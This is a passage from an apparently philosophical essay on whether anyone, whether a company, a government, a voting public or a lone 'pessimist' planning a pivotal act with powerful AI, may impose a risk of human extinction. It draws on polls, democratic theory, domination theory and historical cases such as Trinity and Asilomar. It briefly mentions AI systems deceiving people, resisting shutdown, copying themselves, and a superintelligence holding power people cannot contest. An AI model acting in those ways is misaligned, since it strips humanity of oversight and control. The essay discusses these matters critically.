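More than two billion of the people exposed to this risk are children, and many are too young to consent. Kipnis (2012), in *Vulnerability in Research Subjects*, points out that the Nuremberg Code's insistence on the subject's own consent too hastily ruled out medical research on children. A parent can now usually agree to such research on a child's behalf.

Parents have this power for the child's sake, which limits it. American research rules generally let them enrol a child in a study that offers her no benefit only if the risk is minimal or slightly more. If the study might help her, the risk can be greater, as long as the balance of risk and benefit is at least as good for her as the alternatives. On those terms, a parent who thinks the default risk is 90% could sincerely accept a 40% gamble for his daughter, but a parent who thinks it is 1% could not. Proxy consent therefore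 doesn't resolve the disagreement about risk. It doesn't resolve the veto problem either, because each parent speaks only for his or her own children.

Nobody can consent, in any ordinary sense, on behalf of people who don't exist yet. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, finds the debate about future generations' consent so confused that informed consent gives no reason to restrict genetic engineering. The same is probably true of AI, so any claim future people have against the gamble must rest on something other than their missing consent.

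### What the polls have found

Polls are the nearest thing to asking everyone for consent. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults in the United States between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read that superhuman AI would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, that companies intended to build it, and that supporters promised enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. When asked how its development should proceed, 30% said it should never happen, and about another third said it should wait for confirmation that the technology was safe and controllable.

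The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that 64% of respondents supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

Respondents who knew more about AI were more worried. Among those who scored highly on a test of what AI can already do, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored badly. This counts against the idea that opposition comes from ignorance. But the test included questions about AI's ability to deceive people and resist shutdown, so a high score may partly reflect having already heard the warnings.

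Support for a ban has persisted when pollsters ask about an actual bill. In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely US voters about a proposal in Congress to pause advanced AI development temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently. The news site Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, with majority support among Democrats (72%), independents (70%) and Republicans (63%). The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely US voters, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

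Questions about speed give similar majorities. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of American adults in February 2026 thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people a month later and found that 57% thought it was moving too fast. Yet 44% of the same respondents were optimistic about AI's future and 41% were pessimistic, which means that many people who think AI is moving too fast aren't pessimistic about it.

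These opinions may not be very firm. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain and his colleagues think that people treat the danger as theoretical and that their views could change quickly in a crisis.

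All of these polls surveyed Americans, who are about 4% of the people exposed to the risk. The pollsters did not ask whether people would take a 40% chance of death to escape a 90% one. They also did not ask what chance of extinction people would accept in return for the benefits of superintelligence, so the polls don't show how many would share Aaronson's answer of 2%.

### Why a poll cannot give permission

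Suppose a survey found that 90% of people with a certain heart condition would want a new operation. A surgeon could reasonably expect her next patient with the condition to agree to it. She would still have to ask him, and the survey would not justify operating if he said no.

A person consents by giving someone else permission for a particular act, knowing that her answer will change what the other person may do. Opinion polls leave out almost all of the world's eight billion people. Those who do answer are describing an opinion to a stranger, often about a proposal they first heard of a minute earlier, and have no reason to think that anyone will treat their answers as waiving their right to life.

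A poll can still undermine a claim of consent. Anyone who says that people have tacitly agreed, or would agree if asked, is making a factual claim, and a poll in which two thirds of people say the opposite is good evidence against it. Some people might also be willing to leave the decision to the companies, but few American voters seem to trust them with it. In a Demand Progress poll that Common Dreams also reports, 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety".

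The same polls give little support to a pessimist planning a pivotal act, even though most Americans seem to want somebody to stop superintelligence. The voters in the Data for Progress poll supported a law, which would also forbid building the superhuman AI that a pivotal act would probably need.

### Those who say no

Häggström concludes that individual consent is the wrong standard for projects on this scale, and that AI companies instead need the collective consent of the population. He has in mind elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, but he saw neither condition being met in 2025.

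An election of that kind would be a great improvement on a private decision, but the minority who voted against the gamble would still die with everyone else if it failed. If 70% of humanity agreed to it, that minority would be 2.4 billion people. In medical research with Indigenous peoples, where group consent is an established idea, researchers normally need each participant's own consent as well as the tribe's approval.

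A large majority makes some moral difference. Enoch notes that consent can make an act less seriously wrong without making it permissible, and a gamble that nearly everyone wanted would at least wrong fewer people. But each person who agrees gives up only her own right. Suppose ten patients share a sealed ward with a single air supply. Nine agree to breathe an experimental gas that may cure or kill them, but the tenth, who can't be moved safely, refuses. The nine may feel that she is condemning them, and they may even be right about the gas, but their consent doesn't replace hers, however many of them there are. The hospital may release the gas only if she had already accepted some rule for settling such disputes, or if somebody has the authority to decide for her.

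## Who has authority to decide for those who disagree

The tenth patient on the ward, who refuses the experimental gas, might still have to accept its use if someone has the authority to decide for her. People often accept decisions they opposed. A taxpayer who voted against a tax still owes it, and a jury can send a man to prison over his protests. So an actor who can't get everyone's consent to a gamble may hope to proceed without it by claiming authority over those who refuse.

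### Knowing better

The simplest claim to authority is that the actor understands the danger and other people don't. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this settles who should rule. He calls the step from superior knowledge to a right to decide the "expert/boss fallacy", and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even in medicine, where it would be stupid to settle questions by a vote, a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

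Estlund uses religion to show what would go wrong if knowledge conferred authority. If the Pope knew God's will, Catholics would then have authority over atheists, and the only question left would be whether Catholicism is true. *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund's short statement of the argument, adds that if the Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide whether they were right. An actor with a powerful AI and a 95% doom estimate is in much the same position as those Catholics.

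Estlund requires instead that a justification for authority be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Many mistaken views qualify, but crazy or vicious ones don't, so a Nazi's objection doesn't count. Because reasonable people can suspect any group of experts of unnoticed biases, Estlund conjectures that no way of dividing citizens into the wiser and the less wise would be acceptable to every qualified view. This requirement resembles the demand that probabilities be publicly justified, but it applies to the choice of who decides. The forecasters who studied AI risk for eighty hours and stayed sceptical are neither crazy nor vicious, so the actor's claim to authority over them fails even if the actor is right about AI.

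The economist Bryan Caplan objected in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's requirement comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund conceded that majorities boss people too, but said that some bosses can be legitimate. A harder problem for him is deciding which views count as qualified. A pessimist could say that anyone who shrugs off a 90% chance of extinction is as unqualified as the Nazi, but then whoever acts on that estimate would also be using it to decide who may object to it.

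Estlund thinks people can come under an authority they never agreed to. Suppose I have helped you a great deal lately, and I now ask you to spend an afternoon cleaning my garage under my direction. If it would be wrong of you to refuse, he argues, your refusal has no effect, and you have to follow my instructions as if you had agreed. He calls this normative consent. A pessimist might argue that it is also wrong to refuse a gamble that gives everyone a better chance of living. But Estlund holds that normative consent can only create obligations, so it doesn't permit me to take your car if you wrongly refuse to lend it. Risking people's lives is a much more serious intrusion than taking a car, so even a foolish or selfish refusal of the gamble would stand.

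### Authority as a service

The philosopher Joseph Raz gives expertise a larger role. In *The Problem of Authority*, he defends and adjusts his "service conception", on which authority exists to help the people under it. Its central claim, the normal justification thesis, is that one person has authority over another if following that person's directives would help the other act better on the reasons she already has than relying on her own judgment would. Raz adds that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself, which rules out authority over whom to marry. People don't have to consent to this kind of authority. Since nearly everyone has strong reasons to avoid extinction, an actor who could actually steer people away from it seems to have a strong claim to such authority.

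An example in *Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff, 2016) shows the appeal of giving experts authority. A passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor on board can't perform the resuscitation himself but can tell you how. You have a duty to try to save the passenger, and following the doctor's orders is the best way to do it, so you ought to do what he says because he says it.

But Viehoff argues that an expert's directives can make up for your poor judgment only if you are better at recognising the expert than at judging the matter yourself. Suppose a real expert is right 90% of the time, an impostor 30%, and you 60%. Following someone who claims to be the expert is then worthwhile only if you have a better than even chance of picking the real one. If four people claim to be the expert, only one of them is, and you can't tell them apart, following one at random will make you right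 45% of the time.

He adds that political authority requires that most people have reason to follow the same expert. This is unlikely when the expertise is partly moral, because people can judge an expert's moral record only by their own considered moral views, which differ. A decision to gamble combines a forecast with a moral judgment about how much risk to accept on other people's behalf. Nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, and the forecasting tournament found no link between accuracy and views on existential risk. Someone looking for an expert to obey would have to choose between Yudkowsky's estimate of 95% and LeCun's of 0%, and would probably choose whichever already sounded right.

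So the pessimist fails Raz's test, which many critics consider too lenient. *The Limits of Razian Authority* discusses Scott Hershovitz's objection that Raz's normal justification thesis cannot rule out a rational, expert dictator. Viehoff thinks voters can still reasonably consider expertise when they choose representatives. But an official's authority comes with the office, so if a less wise candidate got the job by mistake, that candidate would have the authority rather than the wiser one.

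A pivotal act raises questions of authority even though it orders nobody to do anything. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) imagines Pre-Emptopolis, where people spend most of their time in an online world whose designers have made forbidden acts impossible. If you try to assault someone, nothing happens. The designers issue no commands, since nobody could disobey them, but residents can still ask what gives the designers the right to decide. Lazar concludes that questions of authority apply to every kind of governing power. Residents of Pre-Emptopolis, like people exposed to a pivotal act, are in one way worse off than people under a bad law, who can at least break it in public and invite others to join them.

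### The case for deciding together

If knowledge doesn't give anyone the right to decide, a defender of democracy has to explain what a vote adds. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano starts from the fact that people who share a world disagree about how to arrange it. They are all fallible, and they tend to understand their own interests better than other people's. If one person imposes her view, even with good intentions, the others have good reason to think that their interests count for less. Christiano concludes that institutions have to treat people as equals in a way that those people can recognise, which he calls public equality. An equal vote does this, but a private decision cannot, because the people affected have no way of seeing whether it was impartial. Someone who overrides the vote puts her judgment above everyone else's and treats them rather like children.

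Christiano's principle of public equality also denies a majority the authority to take away a minority's basic rights, since that would openly treat its members as inferiors. A gamble that endangers everyone in the same way does not obviously treat anyone that way. So his theory may allow a fair vote to bind dissenters, at least for some risks, even though no private decision could.

Immanuel Kant's objection to private decisions, in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), comes from his theory of property. If I fence off unowned land, I claim to give everyone else a new duty to keep off it. Kant thought that one person's will cannot do this to others who are equally free, and that only a will that represents everyone can. He also thought that people without a common authority would be insecure even if they were all good, because each would act on his own opinion of what was right. The objection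 therefore applies as much to a sincere pessimist with an accurate estimate of the risk as to a reckless one.

The pessimist could appeal to Kant, who held that people with no common authority may force one another to set one up, since the world has no common authority over AI. But the authority Kant had in mind would also bind whoever used the force. A pivotal act leaves the actor in charge unless the actor hands control to shared institutions. An act with a 40% chance of killing people is also hard to describe as a way of bringing them under common laws.

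Neither Kant nor Christiano quite settles who should get a vote. Robert Goodin considered this in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Including everyone the decision affects is circular, because who is affected depends on what is decided, which depends on who gets to decide. Goodin avoids this by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, and he accepts that this would give practically everyone a say in practically everything. That sounds absurd for most decisions, and some critics reject the principle because of it, but it matches common sense when a decision could end humanity. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies a similar principle to AI as a whole, claiming that every individual and community affected by AI is entitled to help govern it. This is quite a modest claim about a system that could kill everyone, though an ambitious one about software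 that schedules hospital appointments.

### Whether many heads are better

All of these arguments would hold even if voters made worse decisions than experts. Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a large and varied group can actually decide better. She draws on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found that groups of varied problem solvers can outperform groups of the best ones, because the best ones tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places. For numerical predictions, the benefit of variety follows from simple algebra:

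squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − average squared distance of their guesses from the group's average

Suppose 60% of a town supports a new bridge, and three people guess 20%, 50% and 80%. Their average guess is 50%, which has a squared error of 100. The average squared error of the three guesses is 700, and their average squared distance from 50% is 600. Three people who all guessed 50% would have the same average guess, but each would have to be much more accurate than two of the original three.

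The risk of shared error counts against a small circle of people who worry about AI, have read the same books and mostly know one another, because adding another member helps very little if their errors overlap. But a large public can share an error too. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters choose independently between two options, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Estlund gives the example of 1,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time. He calls their majority almost certain to be right, but the chance is really about 73%, and with 10,000 voters it rises to 98%. If each of those 10,000 were right only 49% of the time, the majority would have a 2% chance of being right. Estlund doubts that anyone can assume voters are better than a coin flip, since people who share a prejudice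 can easily be worse.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that supporters of expert rule can also use Condorcet's theorem, by letting only experts vote. So the theorem is a weak basis for preferring democracy. Estlund's argument requires only that democracy be an acceptable procedure that does better than chance. He compares it to a jury trial, which binds people for the same reason, even when the verdict is wrong. A vigilante has no right to punish a murderer whom a court has properly acquitted, even if the vigilante is right about his guilt. Fairness alone would not be enough to justify democracy, since flipping a coin is also fair and much cheaper than an election.

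The comparison has a limit that helps the pessimist. Estlund thinks some private punishment is permissible where there is no public system of justice, and no public institution now decides whether to risk human extinction. But he also thinks people who lack such a system have a duty to help create one.

### Guardians of the bomb

Robert Dahl considered this choice for nuclear weapons in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He thought that Americans had in effect handed the most important decisions about them to a small group of officials and specialists, without ever really choosing to. He called this guardianship, after Plato's proposal that people of exceptional knowledge and virtue should rule. Dahl took the idea seriously because nuclear strategy was highly technical and most voters knew very little about it.

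His objection was that guardians would need more than technical knowledge. They would also have to understand which ends are worth pursuing, and be disposed to pursue those ends rather than their own interests. Specialists in nuclear weapons had no special claim to either quality. A physicist could calculate what a warhead would do to a city, but her training did not equip her to decide whether to threaten the city, or how much risk of war to accept for the sake of deterrence. Similarly, an AI researcher may know more than anyone about how to train a model, but that experience is poor preparation for judging whether a 40% chance of killing everyone is worth taking.

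Defenders of guardianship can point out that the guardians have so far avoided a nuclear war, which is some evidence of competence, though only survivors could cite it. Dahl's argument is also less decisive against guardians who really had every kind of knowledge. Rost (2026) observes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a superintelligence might appear to meet the demands that Dahl thought no human group could meet. Estlund's question would still apply, since knowing best would not in itself give a machine the authority to rule.

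### Living at someone else's discretion

The complaint so far has been about how the actor decides. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that being at the mercy of somebody who can make such a decision is already a wrong. They begin with two cases. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing there, and some threw rocks or waved guns. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose father said he did not want to be "their real-world mistake". His mother complained that nobody had asked whether the family wanted to take part. In 2020, office cleaners in the United States discovered that their employers had sent them into rooms used by people with Covid-19 without telling them, although one of the companies had carefully informed and protected its technology and finance staff.

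The boy was unhurt, and a cleaner whose complaint Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss did not catch the virus, yet both families seem to have a grievance. Maheshwari and Nyholm explain it with the republican idea of freedom, which the philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to develop. On this view, a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes is still unfree, even if the master never interferes, because the master could. Pettit calls this domination. Similarly, someone who can expose you to danger whenever he chooses controls what you can safely do.

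They describe three features of a dominating risk:

- **Power.** The person imposing the risk usually has power over the people who bear it that they don't have in return. This isn't essential, since two drunk drivers can dominate each other.
- **Dependency.** The people at risk cannot leave the relationship without a heavy cost, such as losing a job.
- **Arbitrariness.** The people at risk have no control over how the power is used. Whoever holds it can act at will, without needing anyone's approval, and with impunity, without having to answer for it afterwards.

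An actor who can take a private gamble with everyone's life fits this description of domination unusually well. Nobody can leave the planet to avoid the gamble, and if it fails, nobody will be left to hold the actor to account. On this view, the wrong begins when the actor becomes able to gamble at will, and unlike the other complaints against the gamble, it doesn't depend on the size of the risk. A contractualist would have very little objection to a one in a million chance of death, but a company that could impose that chance on everyone whenever it liked would still dominate them.

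Maheshwari and Nyholm answer three objections. One is that the cleaners' real problem was their employers' existing power over them, and the risk was only a symptom. They reply that domination comes in degrees and covers particular parts of a person's life, so an employer who already controls a cleaner's hours can extend that control to her health. Another objection is that the account covers too little, because Pettit's idea of freedom applies to adults. The scientist He Jiankui put twin girls at risk when he edited their genes in 2018, but it would be odd to say he wronged them by restricting their republican freedom. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept this and say risks can be wrong for several reasons. Children exposed to an AI gamble must therefore base their complaint on something else, such as the duty not to endanger them.

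The most important objection here is that the account covers too much and brings back the paralysis problem, since driving or throwing a frisbee in a park also exposes strangers to risk without their agreement. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that these cases may involve some domination, but that the benefits often outweigh it. A pessimist will say that saving humanity is a benefit too. Maheshwari and Nyholm could answer the objection better with their own point about arbitrary power. A driver has to pass a test, obey speed limits and answer to a court after an accident, so other people have some control over the risks he imposes.

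Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, answers a similar worry, that nobody could be free if the mere possibility of interference made people unfree, since a mugger might attack anyone. She argues that a person dominates others only if laws and social norms reliably support his power. A slaveholder had the support of courts and neighbours, which a mugger in a well-run country lacks. A frontier AI company is less like the mugger, because the law protects its property, investors pay for its computers, and thousands of people help build its models. A criminal with a stolen superintelligence would have no such support, but Laborde allows that very powerful states may be able to dominate others without it, and so might he.

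Acting in secret would not clear the actor of domination. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, holds that people can be dominated without knowing it, though the person with the power must know. A developer who sincerely believed its AI was harmless might therefore be dangerously careless without dominating anyone, but an executive who publicly gives a 10% chance of catastrophe can't use that defence.

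A pivotal act would end AI companies' power to endanger everyone, but it would put people under the power of a single actor. Whoever can stop every other developer in the world has more unchecked power than any of those developers had. This is a problem for a pessimist who defends the act as freeing people from companies that already dominate them. If the actor relies on a superintelligence, people may never regain control. Rost argues that people can contest a ruler's power only if they can tell when the ruler is abusing it, and that they might be unable to tell this about an AI far more capable than they are.

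### Who authorised the companies

Lazar asks what any governing power is used for, how it is used, and who has the right to use it. Companies that try to align their models with human values are working on the first question. He thinks they do little about the other two, because they decide safety matters by themselves and out of public view. Good decisions alone don't establish a right to govern. Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation, often reaches sensible conclusions by careful procedures, but it exists because Facebook decided to create it. In Lazar's view, the right to govern has to come from the community under that power, through democratic procedures, with a possible exception for rare emergencies.

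In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) argue that public debate had concentrated on guardrails when the public had never agreed to building AGI at all. That choice belonged to "a few people at very few companies". They credit the companies with experiments in consulting the public, but note that a company that invites suggestions still controls the agenda and decides which topics are open to them. They expect investment to outweigh public input when tens of billions of dollars are at stake. Lazar's *Navigating the AGI Reckoning* calls the question of whether to build AGI obvious but under-examined, though it has received more attention since the public backlash against AI began. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes the same charge more angrily, accusing companies that praise democracy of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent.

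A company has some claim to authority if it operates legally in a democracy whose legislature could stop it and has not, and nobody expects a referendum before a firm launches a new phone. But the legislators who wrote the laws that let companies sell software were not deciding whether anyone may risk human extinction. A legislature's failure to act is also weak evidence that it approves, since bills fail for many reasons, including lobbying. If a legislature openly debated the risk and voted to accept it, the company would have a much stronger claim to authority over that country's citizens.

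### What a national government can authorise

Even if a government could claim authority to take this gamble for its own citizens, it would have no such claim over anyone else. Donald Trump won the presidency in 2024 with votes from about 77 million people, just under 1% of those whom an AI gamble would endanger. China's government rules about 17% of humanity, but it did not win a competitive election. A decision by either government would exclude most of the people entitled to a say under Goodin's principle. Christiano's principle seems to support the same conclusion, because he bases the claim to an equal say on roughly equal stakes, and a foreigner has as much to lose from extinction as a citizen.

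Even at home, a government's authority has limits. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff notes that most theorists think no existing state has authority over all its subjects on every matter it makes laws about. A bus driver in Lima is not a subject of the American government at all. She can't vote against its officials or sue them under a constitution that protects her, and she can't escape a risk to all of humanity by moving.

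Governments do endanger foreigners without their consent, most obviously by keeping nuclear weapons and burning fossil fuels. But doing so unpunished doesn't give them the right to do it, and foreigners have objected for decades. A government does have a duty to protect its own citizens, but that duty doesn't entitle it to gamble with foreigners' lives, just as a bodyguard's duty to his client doesn't entitle him to gamble with the lives of bystanders.

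These limits apply much less to stopping a gamble than to taking one. A government that closes a laboratory on its own territory is using its ordinary authority over the people who work there, and the closure doesn't threaten the lives of anyone abroad. Foreigners may lose some benefits, such as a medicine the laboratory would have developed, but countries don't normally have to consult the world before closing a factory. A national government may therefore have the authority to forbid a dangerous AI project even if it lacks the authority to carry one out.

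An agreement between several governments would cover more of the people at risk, but even the United States and China together have only about a fifth of the world's population. Adding more governments helps, though many of them don't answer to the people they govern, so their signatures are weak evidence of what those people would accept. One proposal for addressing this is a global citizens' assembly.

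### If the voters get it wrong

One objection is that voters know very little about AI. Estlund responds to the complaint about voter ignorance in general by noting that parents also do badly when pollsters quiz them about raising healthy children, yet nobody concludes that they can't bring up a child. He claims only that failing a quiz doesn't prove voters incompetent, not that they are competent enough. Steingrüber and Baum take the objection more seriously. They say that anyone who defends democracy by its results has to explain cases in which people seem to vote against their own interests, and they mention Brexit and the climate crisis.

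Polls on AI show little sign of a reckless public, since most Americans surveyed want development to slow down. A pessimist has more reason to fear that voters would reject a gamble that was really their best hope, or would ignore the subject until it was too late. Either would be a serious mistake. But people have no authority to decide if their decisions count only when they are correct, and a pessimist who accepted a vote only when he agreed with the result would again be claiming to know better than the voters.

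Suppose the voters made the opposite mistake and approved a gamble that would very likely kill everyone. Estlund thinks a democratic law can bind people even if it is unjust, but only within limits, which he does not try to specify. A vote for near-certain extinction is surely beyond them. Christiano's theory suggests why, since a majority gets its authority from people's equal standing and cannot use it to destroy that standing, as extinction would. People who voted against such a gamble would be entitled to resist it.

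The two mistakes also differ in how long they last. If people wrongly reject a gamble, they can vote again next year if they are still alive, but wrongly approving one may lead to human extinction, which no later vote could reverse. This is a reason to require more than a bare majority to approve the gamble, perhaps two thirds or three quarters.

### The risk that nobody voted for

A pessimist will object that people might not be alive next year, that nobody voted for the AI race either, and that if the default risk is high, doing nothing leaves everyone exposed to it. Lazar and Pascal would partly agree, since they describe the pursuit of AGI as a choice that "we're already making passively, by default". If the companies lack the authority to impose this risk, it is unfair to treat their race as the neutral starting point and demand a mandate only from those who want to interfere with it.

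But the companies' lack of authority doesn't give the pessimist any. If burglars have broken into a house and might kill the family, a neighbour can shout, call the police and perhaps go in after them. He doesn't have the right to blow up the house just because he thinks that would give the family a slightly better chance of surviving.

The objection does raise a problem for a two-thirds rule. Estlund notes that giving individuals a veto favours the status quo, whether or not it is more just than the alternative, and requiring a supermajority does the same to a lesser degree. If a gamble needed two thirds of the vote, just over a third of the voters could keep everyone in the race. If the default risk really is 90%, they would be imposing that risk on the rest.

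A better rule would apply the same threshold to every option with a substantial chance of killing everyone, including the race. Voters could choose between continuing the race, attempting the gamble and halting development, and the halt would take effect unless one of the two dangerous options won two thirds of the vote. People would still disagree about how dangerous each option was. The old woman who wants superintelligence soon would complain that the rule is biased against her, and it is, because the dangerous options could kill people who never agreed to them. The pessimist would complain that no one could enforce the halt. That may be true, but it is a prediction about how governments and companies would behave after a kind of vote the world has never held.

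## How permission has been sought, and how it could be sought for AI

Nobody has ever asked all of humanity to accept a risk of extinction. But experts have several times thought that an experiment might kill everyone, or at least harm many people outside the laboratory, and somebody had to decide whether to go ahead. Three of these cases are well documented. The first is the Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb. The second is the early work on recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different species. The most recent involves two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) near New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva.

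| Decision | Who estimated the risk | Who reviewed the estimate | Who authorised the act | Who knew beforehand | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity test, 1945 | Physicists on the bomb project | Colleagues on the same project | Presidents Roosevelt and Truman, apparently unaware of the risk | Project scientists and a few superiors | The president and the project's leaders |
| Recombinant DNA in the US, 1974–76 | Molecular biologists, without a figure | About 140 people, mostly biologists, at Asilomar | The National Institutes of Health (NIH), for research it funded | Anyone who read the news | The biologists, the NIH and Congress |
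| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77 | Scientists on both sides | A board of local residents | The city council | The whole city, through public hearings | The city council |
| RHIC, 2000 | Physicists, including a committee picked by the laboratory's director | Outside critics, mostly afterwards | The laboratory and the US Department of Energy | Anyone who read the news | The laboratory, the department and, in theory, a court |
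| LHC, 2008 | Physicists picked by CERN, the European laboratory that runs it | CERN's scientific advisers | CERN and its member states | Anyone who read the news | CERN and its member states |

### The Trinity test

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked his colleagues what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, and he worried that the bomb might start a reaction spreading through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to take a train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, in person. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, did some calculations and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

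Emil Konopinski then studied the question more thoroughly. Such a reaction can spread only if it produces energy faster than the hot air radiates it away, so Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates in a 1946 report. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature they considered. At the highest temperatures, losses were only about 1.6 times gains, but no bomb then planned could heat enough air that much.

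Wiescher and Langanke hold in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024) that nobody could rule out ignition without measurements. Bethe came to disagree. After the war, Time reported him telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", but in the 1970s he wrote that it was "not a matter of probabilities" and was impossible. The pessimistic assumptions largely support him, because they allowed for what nobody had measured. But they didn't cover a remote possibility, mentioned in the 1946 report, that the air could burn in some less simple way, which the three had not analysed.

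Many accounts of Trinity include a threshold of three in a million for the chance of destroying the world. Philip Ball, writing in the magazine Nautilus, traces it to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who reported that Compton would go ahead only if the chance was lower than that. There are good reasons to doubt her account. Many of Compton's quotations in the article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that Compton never saw the calculations. Horgan gives the figure from the same article as slightly less than one in three million, which is about nine times lower.

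If the story is true, one physicist privately set a limit of three in a million on the risk to about 2.3 billion people. A risk at that limit would have meant an expected 7,000 deaths. If the story is false, there is no sign that anyone set a limit.

The presidents' approval was a thin sort of permission. On 30 December 1944 Roosevelt spent about half an hour with the Secretary of War and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. He approved a progress report saying that a full-scale test would probably be desirable. Anders (1988), in *The President and the Atomic Bomb*, thinks it unlikely that they even discussed the test. Truman had a 45-minute briefing in April 1945, and Groves later described his role as "one of noninterference". No known record shows that anyone told either president about atmospheric ignition. (Hitler did hear about it. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked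 the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction would certainly stop, got no clear answer, and passed the worry on. Germany gave up on the bomb for other reasons.)

Compton and Oppenheimer decided in 1942 to continue working while they looked into the danger, because German scientists might also be building a bomb. This is the argument from pessimism, with Germany as the default risk. But Germany surrendered ten weeks before the test, and the project continued. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, told The Real News Network that the scientists "worked harder" after the surrender. They were still at war with Japan, and the bomb was nearly ready. Anyone who starts a gamble to get ahead of a rival should therefore say in advance what would count as the rival dropping out, and who will check.

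Secrecy, not a lack of time, kept the question inside the project. Three years passed between Teller's question and the test, long enough to tell a president or to ask physicists outside the project to look for mistakes. One outsider, Percy Bridgman, did object the year after the test, before the United States exploded a bomb under water. Bridgman, who would win a Nobel Prize for his work on high pressures, admitted that he knew little nuclear physics but thought the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. He was especially worried that the public would turn against science if it found out how weak the case was.

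The world's survival is poor evidence that the decision was good, but there is better evidence that the physics was right. In the early 1950s, scientists used an accelerator at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and found that they fuse less readily than Konopinski and his colleagues had assumed. So the project's physicists were right to be confident, and they could have asked permission and still been right for the same reasons.

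No comparable measurement exists for AI, nor is there an equation for the danger, as there was in 1945. Häggström compares the 1946 report's call for further work with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on its GPT-4 model. OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, said that these risks needed further research, and released it. In both cases the people in charge admitted that they didn't fully understand the risk.

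### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he put the experiment off. In 1974 he and other leading biologists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments of this kind. As far as anyone knows, they all did, although nobody could have forced them to.

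The following February about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to start again. Most were molecular biologists who wanted to do the experiments. They agreed to match the precautions to the danger, with more tightly sealed laboratories for riskier work and weakened bacteria that would probably die outside. They also agreed to hold off on some experiments. In June 1976 the NIH issued detailed rules along these lines for the research it paid for.

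Asilomar shows that scientists can stop, even when they lose something by it and the danger is only suspected. It is a weaker example of getting permission, because the people who lived near the laboratories had no vote, although journalists attended and the public could find out what was happening. Senator Edward Kennedy praised the biologists for thinking about the consequences of their work but complained that they were making public policy in private.

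Cambridge came closer to asking the public. Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky recombinant DNA work, and some of its own scientists objected. The city council held public hearings in June and July 1976, then declared a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, which it later extended. The city manager appointed a review board of residents who did not work on recombinant DNA, including a nurse, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating oil business. Over about four months, the board heard scientists from both sides, at one point in a debate modelled on a trial.

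In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research with more safeguards than the NIH required, including a city committee to oversee it. The next month the council passed an ordinance that also banned the most dangerous category of experiments. The process took less than eight months, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

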